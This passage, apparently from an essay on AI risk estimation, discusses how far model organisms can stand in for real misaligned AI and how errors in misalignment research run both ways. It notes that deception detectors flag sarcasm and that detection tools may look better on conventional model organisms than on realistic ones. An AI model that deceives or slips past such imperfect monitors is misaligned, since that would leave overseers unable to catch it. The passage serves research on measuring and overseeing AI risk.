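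Castle Bravo and the W80 provide no information about how large the risk is when the stand-in is invalid. That risk has to be estimated from what one would have believed about the AI system without the stand-in, and people disagree enormously about it. Two readers who accept the same 20 percent chance of invalidity could put the risk in that case at 0.1 percent and 50 percent, which gives total risks of about 0.8 and 10.8 percent.

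A second stand-in can reduce the problem. If two stand-ins both imply a 1 percent risk, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of being invalid, the chance that both are invalid is 4 percent. If one valid stand-in is enough to support the estimate, the total risk falls from 2.8 to about 1.4 percent. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue for using several risk models, since agreement among models built on different assumptions should increase confidence. But two stand-ins made from the same base model and scored by the same AI judge may well be invalid for the same reason, much as the climate models shared an error in how sea ice responds to warming. The chance that both are invalid could then be close to 20 percent.

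### Which way the errors would run

A failed prediction can mean either more or less misalignment than people feared, and the formula allows for both. In the last row of the table, doubt about the stand-in lowers the estimated risk from 30 to 26 percent. Doubt raises the estimate only when the risk would be higher without the stand-in than with it. Ord and colleagues accept this, and explain that doubt pushes very low estimates up because almost any alternative is higher. The argument from other fields' misses therefore weakens both a company's assurance that its model is almost certainly safe and a confident forecast that future models will turn against their developers.

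Finding a flaw doesn't always raise the risk estimate either. Ord and colleagues describe the safety case for an American particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which rested partly on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and have not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. In 2005, when the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected the argument and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, compared with an earlier limit of two in a billion.

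Some known errors in misalignment research exaggerate the problem. Gupta and colleagues trained a model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and the usual scoring method classed 4.5 to 5.9 percent of its coherent answers as misaligned. A score of 6 percent for a model organism might therefore show only that unusual training disturbs a model. They also tested tools for detecting deception from a model's internal activity, and found that these often flagged sarcasm and translations of somebody else's lie.

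Other errors make the problem look smaller than it is. Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest that detection tools look better on conventional organisms than they would on more realistic ones. Jackson and colleagues warn that risk models cover only the scenarios somebody thought of, so the models' totals are better read as lower limits. This gap is especially serious for loss of control over AI, because there are no historical cases to suggest which scenarios are missing.

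These errors affect different numbers, so they do not simply cancel out. Measured rates of misbehaviour in model organisms may often be too high, while confidence in the tools for catching it is also too high. Someone who corrected both errors would expect fewer misaligned models but expect to miss a larger share of them.

Overlooking a real danger may do far more harm than raising a false alarm, even if the two errors are otherwise alike. Gupta and colleagues consider the objection that demanding strong evidence is therefore unwise. They reply that early findings can justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting before the science is settled, as long as researchers do not describe uncertain evidence as settled.
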